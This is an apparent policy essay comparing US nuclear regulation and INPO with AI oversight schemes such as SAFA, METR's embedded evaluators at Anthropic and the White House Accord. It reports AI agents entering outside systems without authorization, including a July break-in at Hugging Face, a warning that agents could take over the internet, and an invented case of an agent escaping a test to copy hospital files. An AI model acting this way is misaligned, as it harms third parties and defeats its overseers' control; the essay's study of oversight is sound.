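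Another order put the NRC's draft rules under White House review. The agency can therefore no longer show the public early drafts, and people often have only thirty days to comment on the formal proposal. Trump also fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in 2025.

Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, concluded that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. She pointed to Fukushima, where the regulator had in effect let the plant's owner police itself. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the president's orders had "essentially broken" the NRC's independence. Both spoke to CNN, which reported that the NRC's spokesman did not comment on these concerns (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency*).

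Nieh, the current chair, maintains that the NRC is still independent. Mondaq reports him saying in March 2026 that independence does not mean isolation from the rest of the government, and Crowell, a commissioner who has criticised parts of the overhaul, said the same. The commissioners still publicly disagree with their staff and with one another, but Hanson's dismissal gives all of them a reason to be careful about disagreeing with the president.

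The NRC is also losing people. A wave of early retirements began in 2025, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would remove nearly 200 more full-time posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Nieh attributed savings of about forty posts in oversight and thirty in licensing to the ADVANCE Act. Crowell told the senators that the NRC had lost its "most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows.

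So far the smaller staff has worked faster. It reviewed the construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in eighteen months, nine months early. But in the hearing excerpts in EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, Crowell attributed some of this speed to applications arriving one at a time. Another commissioner, Douglas Weaver, replied that the agency was changing its methods, not simply asking fewer people to hurry.

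### Fewer inspections

On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the largest change to the NRC's inspections since 2000. The NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026, SECY-26-0014) set out the plan. Together with earlier changes and a separate plan for security, it would cut routine inspection by 38 percent, from about 2,012 hours a year to roughly 1,250 at a typical two-reactor site.

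Nilsen obtained a breakdown from an internal document, which put the total at 40 percent:

| Type of inspection | Proposed cut in hours |
|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | 56% |
| Security | 48% |
| Radiation protection | 38% |
| Reactor safety | 30% |

The staff argued that plants had improved while inspection had stayed much the same. The yearly number of accident precursors had fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 had occurred at about half the rate of the process's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Findings worse than green had fallen by about 70 percent, although the staff acknowledged that changed security thresholds explained part of the drop. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness "don't yield a lot of safety benefit" because companies now manage those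 areas well. Weaver agreed in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that better performance warranted less oversight. POWER (2026) reports that Maria Korsnick, head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, welcomed the cut as part of the modernisation the industry needs to grow.

But the improvement came while the NRC was inspecting each site for about 2,000 hours a year or more. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* notes that the figure peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The record would look the same whether the inspections were unnecessary or working. The NRC could have found out which by first cutting hours at a few plants and comparing them with the rest, much as it had tested the original process at eight reactors.

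Judging an inspection by its number of findings can also undervalue it. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, argued that engineering inspections mostly produce minor findings because they look for equipment that is close to failing but has not failed yet. Recent inspections had uncovered poor maintenance and testing that could have made plants less safe.

Future findings will also be harder to interpret, because the NRC raised the threshold for recording a problem. Companies must still correct smaller problems, but some of these will appear only in the companies' own records. The number of published findings will therefore fall even if the plants don't change.

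The commissioners changed the staff's plan in two ways, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The staff had wanted to drop the team that checks how a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners kept it, but with two fewer members, a narrower task and a visit every three years. Wright thought resident inspectors could not provide the same fresh perspective (*Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). The commissioners also cut engineering inspections more than the staff had proposed, moving a 175-hour inspection from every year to every three years. That removes about 117 hours of inspection a year from each site. Crowell and Marzano approved the overall plan but wanted to keep the yearly engineering inspection.

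The NRC will review the new engineering inspections after two years. If it spreads them evenly, about a third of plants will not have had one by then.

Each plant keeps at least two resident inspectors, who take over some of the work that visiting specialists used to do. Marzano worried that the extra work would overextend the residents. Seven resident offices were less than 90 percent staffed in 2025, although the NRC says this was better than in previous years.

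In April the commissioners also halved the resources for security inspections. Until now the NRC has led the mock attacks that test a plant's guards. By 2028 the plants will run these drills themselves while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC says it should judge a plant's security as a whole instead of working through a list of separate requirements. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, Lyman compared the new drills to professional wrestling. He has a point about the conflict of interest, since a company that designs its own test has a reason to make it easy to pass.

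The deepest cut is harder to justify by arguing that the industry can regulate itself. WANO's peer reviews neglected emergency preparedness before Fukushima. A plant can also run for decades without its operators finding out whether its emergency plan works, so a good record is less informative about emergency preparedness than about shutdowns.

Some sceptics do not expect a disaster. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chair, told CNN that the reduction was not "evil" in itself but needed careful evaluation. An NRC employee who opposed the cuts expected inspectors to miss things, but did not expect another major accident. Crowell warned that the NRC could become preoccupied with licensing again, as it had been before Three Mile Island. In their March decision, the commissioners themselves referred to the agency's focus shifting "from oversight to licensing".

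### The rule overhaul

The NRC is also rewriting its regulations, which are harder to change than inspection hours. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the main proposal, a 553-page document from 1 July 2026 that combines seventeen sets of changes. The changes affect where companies can build reactors, how they plan for emergencies and how long a renewed licence lasts. Nieh said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism" and let companies choose between routes to a licence. He reasonably argues that rules written for large water-cooled reactors fit other designs badly, and that granting exemptions one by one is slow and unpredictable.

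| Change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New licensing route for any reactor technology | Final since 30 March |
| Cuts to safety and security inspections | Approved in March and April; plant-run security drills by 2028 |
| Reuse of data from government test reactors | Final since October |
| Deadlines for legal challenges to licences | Final, for cases announced from 3 December |
| Narrower role for the NRC's safety advisory committee | Due on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrived by 17 December |
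| Main licensing overhaul | Proposed; in July the NRC aimed to consider a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027 |

Public comment still has some effect. The NRC dropped a plan to limit who could represent people who challenge a licence without a lawyer, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The change to the advisory committee, a group of outside experts that dates from the 1950s, has received less attention. The committee would lose its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within ninety days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The NRC says this will focus the committee on new and important safety questions. But the people best placed to notice a gap in the rules would then have to wait for the commissioners to ask before they could recommend a new one.

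Longstreth and colleagues support faster licensing but warn against doing all this at once. They think the public might lose confidence, and that companies planning to run a reactor for decades need rules that will survive the next election.

### The startups

In April 2026, Camacho asked nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme for new reactors about INPO. Only Natura Resources had joined INPO in any form, through INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, which differs from the membership that utilities have. Oklo hoped to join that programme within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said joining was possible but made no commitment. Two others replied without saying whether they would join, and two did not reply.

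An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit to INPO's system before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small commercial reactors. He also questioned how well INPO's model suits such reactors, which is a fair objection because INPO built its methods around large plants with hundreds of staff. Morris, the former NRC official, said startups hesitate because they question any expense that doesn't directly help them make money and have never seen INPO make a plant more reliable.

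INPO has tried to make joining easier by inviting newcomers onto a committee that helps shape its support for new plants. Some startups that plan to run their own reactors want its help with training operators. In April, its supplier programme had eleven companies, including several new ones such as TerraPower and X-energy. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more and was in early talks with another five. Place said these were most of the leading companies in the field, and that the few INPO had not talked to included some from the pilot programme. The gap is therefore narrower than the figure of one in nine suggests, but some of the companies still outside INPO are in a great hurry.

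Trump set a target of 4 July 2026 for reactors in the pilot programme to sustain a chain reaction. The Energy Department can authorise test reactors without an NRC licence, and NRC staff may observe parts of its review if the company agrees. A company still needs an NRC licence to sell electricity commercially, but since October it has been able to reuse the safety analysis and test data from the government programme. The NRC says it will still judge each application independently.

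This route suits experiments because test reactors are usually small, and engineers learn more from running one than from further calculations. But the Energy Department also promotes the designs it reviews, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did.

Patel's *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad* (2026) reported in August that the department had chosen thirteen more projects from twelve companies for its follow-on scheme. Between June and early November, five reactor designs started a chain reaction, according to POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

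Startups feel less of the fear that led utilities to found INPO. Longstreth and colleagues point out that a startup about to run out of money has little left to lose, and a successful test may save it. They also show how small an accident can cause alarm. In the 1960s, two of 103 fuel assemblies melted at Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. No radiation escaped, but the incident inspired a book called *We Almost Lost Detroit*. Established owners therefore have good reason to want startups in INPO, but they can't make them join. Insurers may later require membership, as NEIL does with utilities.

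### Whether INPO can carry more of the weight

Nieh's case for fewer inspections rests partly on the industry's own safety culture. Suppose, with invented figures, that INPO catches half of the serious hidden faults at a plant and the NRC independently catches 40 percent. Together they miss 30 percent. If the NRC's share falls to 25 percent, INPO has to catch 60 percent to keep the missed share at 30 percent. If INPO's smaller teams catch only 40 percent, the two miss 45 percent. INPO would probably need bigger teams or more frequent visits to compensate for the NRC's cuts, but since 2021 it has moved in the opposite direction.

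INPO also relies on the NRC's power to close a plant, which the cuts leave untouched. At Peach Bottom the NRC acted on a report from engineers working there, so it might have moved just as quickly with fewer inspection hours, as long as it was willing to shut the reactor. For INPO, the NRC's loss of experienced staff and independence may therefore be more damaging than its loss of inspection hours. Nieh puts safety among his first priorities, but he also defines success as "shovels in the ground". Executives who doubt that the NRC would close a plant have less reason to listen to INPO.

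Crowell wrote that INPO's work should complement the NRC's inspections, not replace them. Marzano thought the cuts would make the NRC rely more on companies to find their own faults, and asked for a review of its agreement with INPO. The commissioners agreed to the review but scheduled it to follow an assessment due in December 2028. Until then, the NRC will probably depend more on INPO under terms they agreed on when the NRC did more inspections.

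INPO can do even less about companies that don't join. Aalo is waiting for the NRC's plans, but in February 2026 NRC staff had not yet decided whether the new generation of reactors would have resident inspectors.

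## What AI developers set up after the incidents of 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, already had an industry body before 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety and common standards. The Forum publishes guidance and helps its members share information about threats. But unlike INPO, it has no inspectors, and a member that ignores the guidance faces no penalty.

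During 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies entered outside computer systems without authorization. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision.) In the largest breach, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Nobody had asked them to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged similar but less serious incidents at his company. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he blamed them partly on broken training environments that staff had failed to remove. He thought a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could, within six to twelve months, take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

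That is one executive's guess, which he used to argue for an industry-wide slowdown. The July breach is firmer evidence, because it showed that one AI company's test could harm a company that had no part in it.

### Hassabis's proposal and how FINRA works

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also proposed a standards body in July. He was running Google's AI work at the time and gave up that job in August to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He wanted the US government to back the body, which could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

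FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. Its members pay for it, as INPO's do, but the law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA writes rules for these firms, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve most of them. FINRA's examiners visit the firms and can demand their records. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine the firm, suspend it, or bar a broker from the industry, and it publishes the penalties. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

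Suppose a broker keeps buying and selling shares in a retired customer's account to earn commissions. Every trade leaves a record, so an examiner can compare the trades with what the customer wanted and could afford. Established rules forbid this, and the broker knows them.

An examiner at an AI company would have a harder job. If an agent had escaped from its test environment, the examiner would need a standard for how securely the company should have confined it, and frontier developers have agreed on few such standards. An AI equivalent of FINRA would have to write many of its rules before it could enforce them, and it would need a law to make companies join.

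### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) gave the first details, from unnamed people familiar with the plan. The companies provisionally called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

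Almost everything public about SAFA comes from that one report. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that her publication, The Next Web, had not verified the report. OpenAI confirmed in a statement that the companies were working on a body, but did not confirm what it would do.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026) gives the fullest summary of SAFA's planned functions. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would work out what companies must do to keep the safety promises they have made. It would also certify independent auditors, which matters because a company that can hire anyone may choose an auditor who is easy to satisfy.

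The working group had not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some testing, but people in the industry doubt that it has the money and expertise to keep up. It has also had trouble keeping a leader. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chris Fall left as director in July. Some working group members wanted SAFA to add tests to CAISI's, but nobody had decided how the two would divide the work.

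It was also unclear which companies SAFA would cover. Its organisers expected the first round of evaluations to exclude Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. These developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set that threshold, so a body founded by three companies could decide when their competitors needed evaluating.

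The possible leaders suggest that the companies wanted credibility with both political parties. For chief executive or chair, the working group discussed:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor

ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but 李 says the companies had not contacted everyone on the list. The possible scientific advisers were Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR now evaluates Anthropic, so Barnes would presumably have to stay out of any decision about certifying METR as an auditor.

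The biggest gap in the plan is enforcement. Stan points out that nobody has set out SAFA's powers, and the companies have not said whether it would publish its findings. FINRA gets its powers from federal law and the SEC, but SAFA would have the backing of neither.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order stalled, which Stan attributes to a lack of support within the administration. 李 also mentions public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train most large models. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

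SAFA does not appear to have opened or named a chief executive by early December. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the idea, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating another organisation. This criticism is hard to dismiss because three of the Forum's four founders are now planning SAFA. But if SAFA certifies auditors and sets reporting rules, it will do two things the Forum does not.

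### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei made a more concrete commitment in an essay on 12 September, saying that Anthropic would give an outside team permanent access to the company, similar to an employee's. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) quotes him as saying that these embedded evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety measures, report on incidents, and assess models during training. Assessing models during training matters because agents can cause harm before a company releases them, as they did in July.

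Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that day that his company would "do the same", according to *‘We must slow the pace’* (Financial Express, 2026). He gave no details at the time.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise about a month later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six team members received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and the company encourages those staff to treat them as colleagues.

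The evaluators cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the details of how Anthropic's models are built. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks of its designs, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic may still share a design when it thinks the safety question is important enough. METR also guards against leaks by keeping what its embedded team sees from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

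METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance, but it can't require METR to remove a finding just because it is embarrassing. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the information. INPO, by contrast, keeps its plant evaluations confidential.

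Other evaluators have less freedom. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a three-level system with only METR at the top. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

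Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The company concedes the comparison is imperfect. The examiners' agency can restrict what a bank does, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was not a meaningful check, because it was too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to turn down the audit.

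He wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms, and METR's right to publish addresses part of his criticism. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access after a bad report, outsiders would probably learn of both the report and the withdrawal. But METR can apply pressure only through publicity. It can't stop a training run or delay a release, and friendships may still affect how it words a report.

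Security specialists reacted differently to the team's access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time trying to keep up with its documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the access exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

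Six people may not be a small team by nuclear standards. Twenty INPO evaluators who spend ten working days at a plant every two years put in about 200 days of work. Six METR evaluators working full time for two years would put in more than 2,500. Krell's point about the amount they have to read is stronger. A reactor changes little from year to year, while an AI company keeps training new models and changing the tools around them, so the evaluators can't rely for long on what they learned about the previous model.

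### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies but commits them to less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord is voluntary, and its supporters called it at most "morally binding".

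According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Accord has four layers. A company sets controls on its models, an internal team monitors them, an outside auditor checks the result, and the board oversees the process. Large companies handle their accounts in much the same way, but the law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, and shareholders can read the auditor's opinion.

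The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them out of systems they should not enter |
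| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The rule about unexpected access responds directly to the year's incidents, and the dates are specific enough for outsiders to notice if a company misses one. But hiring an auditor only starts an audit, and a company could meet all four deadlines before the auditor had found anything.

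The companies may also have to hire auditors before SAFA, which is supposed to certify them, exists. They have promised to do so by the end of December. If SAFA isn't ready, they will have to choose auditors without a common test of competence. Anthropic is further along because it already works with METR and Accenture, and it describes the Accord as allowing either auditors or evaluators.

### State law

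States have imposed some binding requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It is mainly a disclosure law, since a company must describe how it uses outside assessors but does not have to hire any. New York has passed a similar law.

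Its definition of an incident is also fairly narrow. A company that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if someone dies or is injured. If an agent only stole files, that might not count unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greatly increased risk of catastrophe.

### The same incident under each arrangement

In an invented example, an agent escapes from a test at a frontier developer and copies files from a hospital's server. Nobody is hurt, and staff notice the next morning and shut the agent down.

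The company could warn the other members through the Frontier Model Forum. Under the Accord, its internal team would look for the control that failed, and the auditor and the board committee might review the repair. The company could do all this without telling the public. It might not have to report the incident to California either, although other laws might require someone to tell the hospital's patients.

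At Anthropic, the METR team could read the internal report, question the engineers and publish its own account, leaving out anything confidential. If staff had ignored a similar warning the month before, the team could point that out too. But Anthropic's managers would still decide whether to stop the tests.

A body with FINRA's powers could demand the records, fine the company and publish the penalty. SAFA might one day require a report, but nobody has announced what would happen if a company didn't send one.

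| Arrangement | Who checks | Who learns the result | What follows a failure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No inspectors | Members, if the company tells them | No penalty | Running since 2023 |
| SAFA | Outside testers and certified auditors, perhaps also SAFA's own staff | Not announced | Not announced | Reported, apparently not launched |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Six METR staff | The public, apart from the redactions | Publicity | In place since October |
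| Evaluators at OpenAI | Outside evaluators | Not announced in the original pledge | Not announced in the original pledge | Promised in September |
| White House Accord | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires | The board committee | No legal penalty | Signed, with the first deadlines on 31 December |
| California's SB 53 | State officials receive reports | The state, and the public for published frameworks | Fines | In force |

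### The statements of 30 November

The companies themselves then argued that voluntary measures were not enough. On 30 November several of their leaders published statements within hours of each other, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) recounts in a reprint of an Axios article. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went into the most detail. He outlined a federal law with five parts:

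- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they only use internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help develop its successors.
- The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities had passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

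The waiting period is meant to stop a company from using each model to build the next one faster than its staff can check them. The power to block training would give AI a backstop regulator, which none of the September and October arrangements provided.

Amodei welcomed the Accord but thought that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they had followed every rule. A single weak federal law would have better suited a company that only wanted protection from regulation.

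Anthropic had also begun to slow down slightly. It delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei denied that a safety incident was the reason. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety work, and the company planned to move more than a hundred others. It also planned to try waiting fourteen days before using a newly trained model in research on later ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, which illustrates how much a company is willing to slow down while its competitors are free to continue.

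Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. A company would have to prove that its safeguards worked before crossing the next limit. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global agreement to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation". These proposals describe what everyone should do, and only Anthropic published its own alongside a list of steps it had already taken. Outsiders can check most of those steps only through METR or by waiting until January.

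### Companies that prefer to act alone

Meta opposes a common safety body. Zuckerberg argues that each company should be responsible for making its own products safe, ETV Bharat reports. Huang made much the same argument at a meeting that King Charles held in September, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). A few days later, Huang said that if AI companies could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down".

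This position has some merit. A company usually understands its own models best, and a common standard could spread one mistake to everyone. Both companies also signed the Accord, which fits their argument fairly well because each signatory sets its own controls and hires its own auditor. But the agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Nvidia also has a commercial interest here, since a slowdown in training would probably reduce demand for its chips.

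David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators more easily than startups can. If these cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while one with $50 million would spend 20 percent.

A law can exempt small companies, as California's does by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But Axios points out that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. So lawmakers must choose between burdening small developers and leaving some risky models unchecked. Sacks is right about the cost, but it is as much a reason to subsidise some evaluations as to drop them.

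Rivals who agree to slow down together may also look like a cartel, because competition law normally forbids companies from agreeing to limit what they produce, whatever their reasons. In September, Amodei asked the government for an antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss limits on progress. SAFA's reported functions would be easier to defend because they do not include such limits. Even so, 李 reports concern within the industry that SAFA's standards could keep out competitors, particularly developers of open models.

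Some smaller developers have accepted common commitments. In November, Canada, France and four other governments backed a Paris declaration on AI safety alongside ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and two much smaller developers, Cohere of Canada and Mistral of France. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, warn others early about dangers, and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce the declaration.

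### Those who want binding law

Other critics think all these promises are too weak. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Critics could also point to the ten principles that King Charles launched on 4 December, which include one that developers should build AI to be safe and honest. Freedom Bunker reports that AI companies helped draft the principles but none had formally signed them, and that the principles have no enforcement or reporting requirements.

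Amodei's proposal for a law did not satisfy these critics either. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and thinks the company encourages the race towards more powerful AI by taking part in it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who wants to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do so.

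Congress had passed neither a ban nor Amodei's milder rules by early December. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. A company could not simply withdraw from a ban, as it can from a voluntary pledge. But officials would still have to define which models are too powerful and detect any company secretly training one. They would need inspectors at every company capable of building such a model, with at least as much access as METR has at Anthropic.

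## Whether AI developers meet the conditions that sustained INPO

Many critics dismiss the comparison between AI and nuclear power because training a model has little in common with running a reactor. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The same differences come up repeatedly in these works: AI is software, it develops faster, private companies lead it, outsiders struggle to monitor it, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz argues that the comparison can still help, because knowing why a nuclear arrangement would fail for AI is useful. She finds the works on domestic safety rules fairly optimistic.

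In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) examined industry consortia in aviation and nuclear power. They argue that voluntary schemes can play an important part in governing AI because they use the companies' own expertise. This claim is modest, since a scheme can be useful and still be far weaker than INPO. They make five recommendations to consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum and two to national regulators.

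### Shared fate

Trout thinks AI developers are in much the same position as the utilities were. A rare, heavily publicised disaster at one company could ruin all their reputations, and in the worst case the public might reject the technology for a generation. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, also calls the companies hostages of one another in his Live Science opinion piece, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*.

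Trout also points out a danger that would exist even if every company meant well. If several developers each decide alone whether a powerful model is safe to release, one mistaken judgement is enough to cause harm. If each of five developers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 23 percent. This is a good reason for developers to share information before a release.

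However, AI customers who lose confidence in one developer can move to another, whereas a household near Harrisburg could not switch to a better-run utility. An accident at one AI developer might therefore bring customers to the others. Trout expects customers to compare everyday reliability fairly well but not the risk of a rare disaster. After a disaster, then, they might distrust every developer or avoid only the one in the news.

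The companies also have different amounts to lose. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses, much as the big oil companies had wells outside the Gulf of Mexico. A company that sells little except AI models is more like a utility whose main asset was a reactor. Meta's opposition to a common safety body fits this pattern, but Google's support for one doesn't.

### Few companies, but fierce rivals

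David Victor, the INPO adviser, thinks the small number of leading AI companies would help self-regulation. He argues in a Los Angeles Times opinion piece that a consortium of just a few could control most of the frontier market. A small group can coordinate more easily, and each member suffers a larger share of the damage it causes.

But with so few companies, every peer evaluator would work for a direct competitor. INPO can usually find an experienced person whose employer doesn't compete with the plant. If five AI developers inspected each other, one that received a harsh report could easily retaliate when its turn came to inspect.

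Competition is a more serious problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that any one of five developers can win $1 billion of business from the others by skipping two months of safety work. Skipping this work adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost each developer $20 billion.

| | Business gained | Expected cost of disaster | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer skips the work: its own result | +$1 billion | −$0.2 billion | +$0.8 billion |
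| The same case: each of the other four | −$0.25 billion | −$0.2 billion | −$0.45 billion |
| All five skip the work: each developer | 0 | −$1 billion | −$1 billion |

Utilities faced a similar temptation to save on maintenance, but a utility that skimped on it did not take its neighbours' customers. Careful AI developers lose business to a careless one, which gives them a reason to copy it. If inspectors had a one in four chance of catching the shortcut, the penalty would have to exceed $3.2 billion to deter it. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

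The real numbers are unknown, but Trout gives reasons to think the temptation is strong. Several company leaders talk as if whoever builds the most powerful AI first could decide humanity's future. Startups have to grow quickly or lose their investors. Competition does encourage some safety work, because customers want models that make fewer mistakes. But customers can't see whether a company has reduced the risk of a rare catastrophe, so the company gains little by reducing it. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Trout cites, 70 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

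One study in Hatz's review models competition over new technology and finds that safety investments can increase risk if they encourage companies to deploy immature systems sooner. In the model, competition also appears especially dangerous when rivals are closely matched.

### Liability and insurance

Reactor owners share liability by law and buy insurance from a company they own together. AI developers have no such arrangement. Trout reports that existing policies probably cover most small AI accidents, but that insurers almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers also limit what they pay for any single error. If a developer's agents shut down a power grid, its insurance would probably pay little or nothing.

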